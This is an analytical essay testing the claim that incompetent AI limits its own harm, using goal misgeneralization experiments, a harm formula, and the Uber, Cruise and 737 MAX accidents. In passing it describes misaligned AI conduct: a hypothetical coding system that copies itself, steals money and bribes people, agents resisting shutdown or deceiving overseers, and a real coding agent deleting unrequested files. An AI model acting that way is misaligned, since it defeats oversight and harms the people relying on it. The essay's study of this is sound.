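# Do high-stakes failures refute the claim that incompetent AI limits its own harm?

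## The claim that incompetence limits its own harm

AI alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. They distinguish systems that lack a skill their task needs from systems that have the skill but use it for something nobody wanted. Some consider the skilful system more dangerous because they accept the self-limiting claim, which holds that a system that cannot act well cannot do much damage either. Critics answer that incompetent systems have killed people, lost fortunes and shut down infrastructure when they controlled something dangerous. Who is right depends largely on what the claim says, and it is most persuasive in the case of a small experiment from 2022.

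*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions, in a simulated landscape full of obstacles. The agent has to visit several coloured spheres (five in the tests) in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, with a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere. During training, a second bot, the "expert", would visit the spheres in the right order for part of an episode, and the agent learned to follow it. By the end of training, the agent typically got the order right on its first try.

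The researchers then flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing recognisable. An agent that stands idle or moves at random in this world usually finishes with a reward of 0 or 1, so the breakdown did almost no harm. In a second test, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before, but collected repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. It could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong.

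The agent with the flipped view is a case of *capability failure*, in which a system does badly because it lacks a skill the task needs or loses that skill in a new situation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call the version that appears in new situations "capability misgeneralization". The agent behind the anti-expert is a case of *wrong-goal pursuit*, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. Nobody rewarded this agent for following, and the feedback in training was correct, but it still learned to follow. Wrong-goal pursuit that arises in this way is called *goal misgeneralization*.

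Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task. The network doesn't need to have a desire, or even represent the goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but does some other task well instead. They call their definition of capability provisional.

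Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line with probabilities. Take a path τ that the system followed in a new environment and ask which explanation makes it more likely: that an "agent" was pursuing some reward, or that a "device" was running through a fixed rule. If the reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

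the failure is one of goal. In a grid maze small enough for the sums, a policy that walked reliably to the place where the target used to be came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. A policy that got stuck once the researchers had moved its starting square came out at about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so it is no use for sorting the failures of a car or a trading program.

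Both definitions rightly classify failures by their cause, without mentioning harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If the definitions included the amount of damage, the claim that incompetence limits its own harm would be true by definition. Because they don't, it is an empirical claim that could be false.

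### What its proponents say

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They also counted capability failures, which were runs where the agent died or got stuck. They suggest that the agent with the wrong goal "might be more dangerous" because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. For this point they cite formal work on proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins that a system optimizes in place of what people want. They say the only risks from capability failures are "accidents due to incompetence".

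The idea appeared a few years earlier in Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), which discusses learned systems that run their own search for ways to reach an objective. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working when its circumstances change. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. In a new situation, a system may lose capability and simply break, or it may stay capable but become less aligned and competently achieve something else. The competent failure "seems in general more dangerous", since a capable enough agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called the two failures benign and malign.) More robustness is therefore not always good. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we would rather have total confusion in a new situation than competence aimed at the wrong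 thing, but concedes that nobody had a way to measure either axis.

Ngo and colleagues supply a mechanism, using a hypothetical system that plans with two learned parts. One predicts what each action will lead to, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Improving the predictor reduces capability failures because the system blunders less. But if the scorer is biased, the system has a wrong goal, and a better predictor more reliably leads it to outcomes that people do not want.

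Another experiment by Shah and colleagues seems to show this happening over time. An agent earned reward by chopping trees in a small grid, where trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first it acted at random and seldom felled anything, so the grid stayed full. Once it got good at chopping, it cleared every tree in most copies of the environment, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

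Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a more recent and more careful version of the claim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They separate misalignment, where a system in some sense knows that it is causing harm its developers did not intend, from "mistakes", where it does not know. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage. They find it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan.

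That judgment covers only "severe" harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly harm humanity, and a regional blackout or a few hundred deaths would presumably fall short of it. The reason Shah, Irpan and colleagues give is mostly about existing safeguards. Industries that fear accidents already have safety engineering, and systems that face adversaries already have defences that should stop honest mistakes too. The stuck agent suggests a different argument, because it was harmless without any safety engineering. They also think severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in military applications and in research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone realising it.

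### The argument written out

Langosco and Mikulik state the conclusion in a few lines and leave most of the steps to the reader. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. A system that fails for lack of skill achieves little, good or bad.
2. Its failure is easy to see.
3. It does nothing to resist correction.
4. So the harm it does stays small.

The first premise comes from the flipped view. The second draws on Shah and colleagues, who expect the worst failures of systems with wrong goals to come when a model actively tricks people into believing that it is doing what they want. A system that is merely broken doesn't try to deceive anyone. The third premise reverses Mikulik's remark about shutdown.

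If the first premise is true without exception, the others are hardly needed, because there is little harm to interrupt. The second and third matter when a system is doing damage. Under these premises, people will notice the failure and the system will not stop them from stepping in. Even then, the failure can still be ruinous if the damage is complete before anyone intervenes. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that somebody able to stop the system will do so soon enough.

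The conclusion also has a strong version, that capability failures are nearly harmless, and a comparative version, that they may be bad but their worst case is milder than that of pursuing the wrong goal. The sentence from Langosco and colleagues does not support the strong version, though the word "only" suggests it, because an "accident" can be anything from a dented bumper to a reactor fire. Langosco and Mikulik make only the comparative claim when they write "might be more dangerous" and "seems in general more dangerous".

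One well-documented catastrophe would refute the strong version, provided that it really was a capability failure, but the comparative version could survive many. It compares the worst harm incompetence can do with the worst harm an AI can do by pursuing the wrong goal, and the size of the second is so far a matter of argument. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a coding system whose goal is to have people click the "merge" button on its work, and which ends up running illicit copies of itself, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to click. They expect the story to be quite implausible as written. The sceptical *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. The comparison is therefore between recorded accidents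 and projected ones. This doesn't refute the comparative version, since a worst case may be real before it has happened, but it does mean that counting deaths on either side won't settle the matter.

The choice between the strong and comparative versions affects which research seems worth doing. A commenter on Mikulik's note argues that capability failures seem much more benign than alignment failures and may go away as systems grow, while alignment failures may get worse, so telling them apart helps researchers decide what to work on. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conflict over such priorities. People who worry about harms from incompetence may want language models to make things up less often, while people who worry about an AI takeover may object to that work because it makes the models more competent. Forgoing the work would do little harm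 under the strong version, which holds that incompetence is nearly harmless, but under the comparative version it would leave harm that someone has to estimate.

### How old the evidence is

The experiments with spheres, coins and trees are dated. They come from 2022 and involve programs trained to play games. Another agent trained by Langosco and colleagues hoarded keys and ignored the chests they open, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain what goal misgeneralization is. Langosco and colleagues meant that experiment to show that the phenomenon exists. Many of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* were likewise built to display it, and Shah's team warns that they reveal little about how often it occurs.

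Newer work has moved to language models, and some of it makes the self-limiting claim matter more than it did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question or programming task again and again, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same each time, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The models tested included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that future systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, a large part of the damage from AI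 will come from the kind of failure that should be mild if incompetence limits its own harm.

The inference has limits, some of which the researchers state. They chose tasks where they considered the training objective close to the intended one, and they worry that bias would dominate where it is not. Variance is also not the same as incompetence. A system that misreads a certain kind of image the same way every time clearly has a capability failure, but this method would count the error as bias.

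It is also still hard to tell planned harm from mistakes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, uses the agent's written reasoning to judge whether it planned the harm or caused it by mistake while trying to do something innocent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from real use, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing its own objective or may have misunderstood the request, and the study calls the boundary between the two "inherently blurred".

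### The objection

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work," and they assemble case studies of systems that harmed people by failing to function. They complain that scholars and policymakers ask whether a system's values are right without first asking whether it works at all. Their cases support the objection's starting point, that incompetence is common in practice and already harms people.

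The strongest form of the objection holds that a system needs competence to cause harm only when it has to find the means itself. A system given control of a car, an exchange's order book (the running list of offers to buy and sell), a drug dose or a missile already has the means. The car has the same mass and speed whether or not its software can distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow. In such settings wrong actions do grave harm, and an incompetent system readily produces them.

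The sphere experiment proves less than it appears to, because both agents' scores depended partly on the environment. The argument for the first premise attributes them to the agents alone. The flipped agent scored about zero because standing still had no penalty in that landscape. If the designers had penalized every second spent at the top of the map, they could have made the same agent's score as low as they chose. The other agent scored low partly because the researchers had given it a guide that was wrong every time.

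That premise has a second weakness. Turning the picture upside down disabled the agent almost completely because everything it did depended on what it saw. A deployed system is more likely to suffer a *partial failure*, in which it loses one skill but keeps its others, along with its speed and authority. A car that misjudges one object can still accelerate smoothly and hold its lane. Mikulik split robustness into two axes but kept "capabilities" as a single axis, as though a system loses all its skills at once. Shah's team reads the tree-chopping agent as a case of goal misgeneralization, but one could also describe it as good at chopping trees and bad at foreseeing the consequences, which would make the loss of the forest the result of a partial failure.

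The cases that critics bring against the claim challenge different parts of it. Vehicles that keep moving after they misjudge the road challenge the first premise, because the system has failed and still achieves a great deal in the physical sense. Failures in trading and infrastructure also contradict the first premise, but they can be consistent with the second and third. The losses may be obvious within minutes and the program may stop as soon as anyone tells it to, but the damage is still enormous because the program acted faster than the people in charge could respond. These failures therefore also contradict the unstated assumption about time. Medical errors challenge the second premise, since a wrong dose can look just like a right one and the system may repeat it from patient to patient before anybody thinks to check.

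With weapons, the third premise can be true without limiting harm. A missile in flight may be impossible to recall even if it does not resist correction. An attack-warning system that raises a false alarm has done almost nothing itself, which is consistent with the first premise. It has put a message on a screen, and the harm depends on what the people reading it do next.

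## What determines how much harm a failure does

The damage a failing system does depends on the hazard it controls, the rate at which it acts wrongly, how long it carries on, and how far the trouble spreads to other systems. How long it carries on before a person or a safeguard stops it is the *time to intervention*. Leaving spread aside for the moment, a rough formula ties the rest together:

direct harm = min(C, r × l × T)

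Here r is the number of bad actions per minute, l is the loss from each one, T is the time to intervention in minutes, and C is the value of everything within the system's reach. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts, because a system cannot lose more than it can reach. Any harm passed on to other systems is extra. The formula is only an aid to thinking, since real losses vary from one action to the next. It covers the size of the harm once a failure has begun and leaves out how likely the failure was.

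Suppose a company's purchasing program takes 20 actions a minute and 5% of them are bad. That is one bad action a minute, and each costs the company $2,000. The same incompetent program loses the company $6,000 if somebody stops it after 3 minutes and $360,000 if nobody checks on it for 3 hours.

Now suppose the program can draw only on an account holding $50,000. The money runs out after 25 minutes, and the rest of the 3 hours costs nothing more. With $10 million in the account and nobody in the office for 48 hours, the same program loses $5.76 million. (The trading firm Knight Capital, which lost a fortune to faulty software in 2012, had a great deal within the program's reach and a very high rate of bad actions.)

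Skill is not in the formula, but it matters indirectly, mostly by changing r. A better program that errs in 1% of its actions loses $72,000 in 3 hours. That is a fifth of what the clumsy program loses in the same time, but twelve times what the clumsy program loses in 3 minutes. Skill may also lengthen T, since people tend to stop checking things that rarely go wrong. If the better program's owners check it only once a day, it can lose $576,000 before they notice.

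In these terms, the self-limiting claim is that when a system lacks skill, r or l falls to almost nothing. That was true of the agent with the flipped view. But l and C depend largely on the *deployment context*, which is what a system is connected to, what it is allowed to do, and which people and devices can stop it. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that the harm AI could do at the time was limited to the power people put directly in its control. Those who fear capable systems reply that such a system might change its own limits, but a merely incompetent one is limited to the C it was given, which may be large.

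### Partial failure

People who claim that incompetent AI limits its own harm usually imagine a total breakdown. Computer scientists have long used a similar model of failure, called "fail-stop". Bocchi, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *A model of actors and grey failures*, observe that models of interacting programs tend to assume a program is either working or permanently stopped, and that everyone knows which. Real systems often suffer "grey failures" instead, which may be hidden, partial or temporary, and may lead to a crash or an overload only later.

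The purchasing program illustrates how a partial failure does harm. A supplier starts quoting prices per item instead of per box, and the program misreads the new list. It can still find suppliers, fill in orders and pay on time, so every mistaken order goes through. The orders are well formed, so software that watches for crashes and garbled output raises no alarm, and the owners see no reason to take away the program's authority to spend. It keeps ordering at full speed until somebody notices the bill.

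If the program had lost all its skills, it would have bought nothing. Because its other skills still worked, a misreading led to a stream of purchases, and the problem stayed hidden in the meantime. The harm did require some competence, as defenders of the self-limiting claim can fairly point out. But the claim was supposed to reassure us about systems that fail for lack of skill, and most systems that fail for lack of one skill still have others.

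The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can fail for lack of one narrow skill. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, which produced spurious signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the software followed its specification, took the signals to mean that the craft had landed, and switched off the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs, engines and software all worked as designed, but nobody had given the craft a way to distinguish the movement of its legs from contact with the ground. Switching off is about as close as a machine can get to doing nothing, yet it destroyed the spacecraft, because inactivity is safe only when nothing depends on the system continuing to act.

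In a grey failure, a kind of partial failure, parts of a service deteriorate while the monitors report that all is well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working system of AI agents, cites earlier research that identified grey failure as the cause of most incidents in cloud computing. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers every routine check although one of its processor cores is faulty. The applications running on it become extremely slow, but the monitoring software reports that the machine is healthy.

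The agent study can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur among AI agents, because its collection contains only silent failures. Staff handled obvious crashes as routine work and didn't write investigations of them. This lends some support to the self-limiting claim, at least for total breakdowns, which people do seem to notice and fix.

*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the idea to networks of language-model agents. A degraded agent still answers its neighbours with well-formed responses, but solves some tasks less well than usual. If it degrades at task b and the network first isolates it at task c, the time to intervention runs from b to c, counted in tasks instead of minutes.

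### Scharre's damage potential

Weapons are a useful test case because they do harm even when they work. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) considers a weapon that performs its basic functions under most conditions but starts to select the wrong targets. Its "damage potential" is the damage it could do before a human operator could correct the failure. This depends on the inherent hazard of its task and surroundings, the time between failure and correction, how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries, and its geographic reach.

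How quickly a failure is corrected depends partly on the kind of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the person halts it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can supervise it and step in while it works. A person on the loop may have little control in practice. Scharre gives the example of an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic, for whom being offered the steering wheel is "merely the illusion of control".

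Scharre then compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting software and make the same error of mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and needs a known or likely target at launch. It can strike a wrong object only if one lies within its narrow field of view, and the crew can then choose not to fire another. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for a radar. Its operators may be unable to recall it, but each Harpy can destroy only one target.

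The other two weapons are hypothetical drones. One needs a person to approve every strike, which keeps its damage potential close to the HARM's. The other needs no approval, carries several missiles and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours. It could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

The software is equally bad in all four weapons, so the differences in harm come entirely from what surrounds it, which illustrates the formula. Scharre's reach is slightly broader than C, though, because a weapon that covers more ground also encounters more things it might misidentify, which can raise r.

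Scharre adds a factor missing from the purchasing example, which is the number of copies that share a flaw. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and a military has to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of every copy in use. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. AI systems whose errors vary from run to run, as they often did in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, might be similarly protected, because copies that err at random would not all fail together. But copies would fail together if they all misread the same signal in the same way.

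Scharre's comparison of autonomous weapons with people concerns how bad a failure could become, not how likely it is. He allows that autonomous weapons may fail less often. The comparison was largely a thought experiment, since he noted in 2016 that such weapons generally did not yet exist.

### Failures that spread

A failure can also cause harm beyond the system where it started, when other systems depend on that system or react to its failure. This is called a *cascade*. In October 2025, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, a timing fault in the address records for one of Amazon's cloud databases spread to 141 of the company's services.

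A cascade can continue after its original cause is removed. When Slack, the workplace messaging service, went down in February 2022, its cache (a fast store of frequently used data) began to miss more requests. Those requests went to the main database and overloaded it. The database then could not refill the cache, so requests kept missing the cache and the overload continued.

When AI agents work in teams, errors can spread less noticeably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's mistake as valid input and builds on it, often with broader consequences at each step. Agents built on the same model may share blind spots, so one may not catch another's error. The report cites a study of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of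 failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

The best-known theory of such accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, about the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant two years earlier. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways their designers didn't anticipate and their operators can't follow at the time. If such a system is also "tightly coupled", a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others, leaving no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because they result from these properties of the system, even if they are rare.

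In Scharre's retelling, the Three Mile Island accident began when moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release steam but then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck relief valve after two hours and 20 minutes.

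The operators had been intervening throughout, but they misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water, which Perrow says made a serious accident worse. T is only meaningful in a case like this if it is the time until the *right* intervention. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned against cutting back the water after a similar incident in Ohio in 1977, but the company didn't send the warning to the plants that used its equipment until after Three Mile Island.

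The accident killed nobody, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Every individual fault was minor, so the accident is hard to reconcile with the idea that small failures of competence do small harm. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment must explain the interactions involved, and that calling an AI product "complex" does not explain them.

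In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. That rules out the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which Scharre uses as an example, because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Bourrier (2011) also notes that normal accident theory applies to very few accidents. For other accidents, the label may be less useful than Perrow's practical advice, which is to divide systems into modules so that one module's failure does not bring down the others, and to consider abandoning potentially catastrophic systems that cannot be divided.

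### The reply from high-reliability organizations

Even if accidents in such systems are inevitable, some organizations have very few. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and concluded that the right habits can keep dangerous technology safe for long periods. Dietterich (2018) summarizes their findings in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. These organizations study near misses and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations, keep a few people constantly aware of the whole operation, and practise improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work. Most of these habits help people notice a failure sooner or respond to it better, so they shorten T without requiring a more skilful machine.

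Leveson and colleagues criticize both camps. Perrow classes nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Refineries and chemical plants, which his scheme puts in a safer class, have high accident rates. Leveson's team argues that he ranks systems by how likely an accident is and neglects how much harm one could do. For example, a chemical plant can release a toxic cloud and a bakery can't, although both transform materials.

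The organizations with good records were often not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because aborting almost always leaves the aircraft safe. Aborting can be more dangerous at a busy airport, where planes that broke off a landing have come too close to others taking off on a crossing runway. How much the ability to stop a system limits harm therefore depends on how safe the system is once stopped.

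Leveson's team also doubts that the habits transfer easily. The researchers who studied the habits picked organizations with good records, so their work cannot show that the habits produced those records. The technology in those organizations had changed slowly, and the aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather. Few companies deploying AI have technology that changes so slowly or can postpone work so freely.

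The dispute is difficult to settle by counting accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a future normal accident, and that whether an accident qualifies as normal often depends on where an analyst draws the system's boundaries. Williams and Yampolskiy report one attempt to reconcile the two sides, which holds that each is right at a different time. An organization starts out careful, but its good record makes it complacent, and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. Then an emergency requires close coordination that its staff can no longer manage.

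The reply is therefore strong, but only where an organization has the time and staff to act on a warning. Dietterich makes the same point about AI, using face recognition as an example. Across 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with that if staff checked every alarm. An officer wearing a camera and facing someone who may be armed would have no time to check.

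## Vehicles that keep moving after they misjudge the road

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to correct its mistakes. Stopping is not always safe, because a car needs time and distance to stop and can stop in the wrong place.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

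| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
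| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the impact. The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a "goal" typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software therefore kept treating Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object that was either standing still or about to travel alongside the car. Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

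With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car couldn't avoid a collision within the software's braking limit of 0.71 g, and Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

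The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. It was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. If the brakes took a quarter of a second to take effect, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph, with a fifth of the energy it actually had. With earlier, gentler braking, the car could have stopped in time even within Uber's braking limits, if it had started two and a half seconds before impact, when the software judged that she was travelling along the next lane.

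According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own account, and the company already knew what the software had to detect, but it suggests that the car had enough information and its original software failed to use it. The failure was partial, since the steering, speed control and sensors all worked and the system reported no fault.

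The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had removed a second operator from its test cars, rarely checked recordings of the remaining one, and switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

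The harm was limited mainly because one car can hit only what lies in its path. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the crash, and the SUV stopped 189 feet past the point of impact.

### When stopping is unsafe

Engineers can program a car to go somewhere safe and stop after a collision. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, programmed its cars to do this, and the manoeuvre worsened the company's most serious accident. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from investigations that Cruise commissioned.

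On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where an empty Cruise car was approaching. The Cruise car had tracked her for more than half a minute. It had accelerated while she crossed its lane because its software predicted she would be clear in time. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility.

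The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the car sped up slightly and didn't command braking until a quarter of a second before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped completely 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and set off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor collision in traffic, but the software had misclassified this one as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, also found an error in the car's estimate of its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how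 GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she survived with severe injuries.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car stopped because her body was resisting the movement of a wheel, and the software detected the wheel slipping, switched to a degraded mode and slowed the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software never recognised that a person was trapped. Without the slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

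Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff before moving again. He also notes that a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest possible risk. Pulling over to the kerb may be safest after an ordinary collision, but after running someone over, it is safest for the car to stay where it is. The software has to detect what has just happened to choose between the two, so a car that has misjudged the road may also misjudge how to stop.

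Other evidence suggests that Cruise cars were usually harmless once they had stopped. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed cases in which Cruise cars had become immobilized. None had led to a crash or injury, though NHTSA concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood. Hard braking had a worse record. NHTSA examined 7,632 such events and determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 reported crashes. Defenders of the self-limiting claim would expect a stationary car to be usually harmless, but a car needs some competence to stop safely.

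Dealing with the rest of the fleet took much longer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Part of the delay came from how Cruise described the crash to officials, since a regulator can't act quickly on a failure it doesn't know about. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise 2024). More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but they did not point it out, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably made the video hard to see. Quinn Emanuel did not find that staff had intended to mislead anyone.

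### One false sensor reading on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows a similar problem in a machine that cannot stop in flight. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to improve the aircraft's handling when a pilot was flying manually with the nose high and the flaps retracted. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning.

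MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight out of Jakarta. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that mechanics had installed the sensor as a replacement the day before, and that investigators found it was not properly calibrated.

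With the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for a few seconds. The captain used a switch to raise it again, and soon afterwards MCAS pushed it back down. This happened more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain's corrections mostly offset MCAS, but he then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. In less than a minute, the stabilizer moved almost to its nose-down limit. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

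MCAS did have a harmless default, because pilots could cut off the motor that moved the stabilizer and adjust it by hand. The night before, another crew had done this when the same aircraft had the same trouble, and they landed safely. They reported some of the faults but not their use of the cut-off. Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts, and had designed it on the assumption that they would respond within three seconds. The crew on the Lion Air flight that crashed never identified the problem. They were also dealing with a vibrating control column, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and calls from air traffic control.

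However we describe its goal, MCAS lacked the fairly simple ability to compare two sensors. The aircraft's second sensor, on the right side, disagreed with the first by 21 degrees throughout the flight. A system that compared them could have stopped acting, leaving the pilots to cope only with the false warnings.

Every MAX had the same design. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, after a false reading from the same kind of sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and it was still out of service that October. Grounding prevents further crashes even before anyone repairs the software. Regulators could have grounded the MAX after the first crash too, but they would have had to act on a single accident whose cause investigators were still working out.

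### One error in thousands of cars

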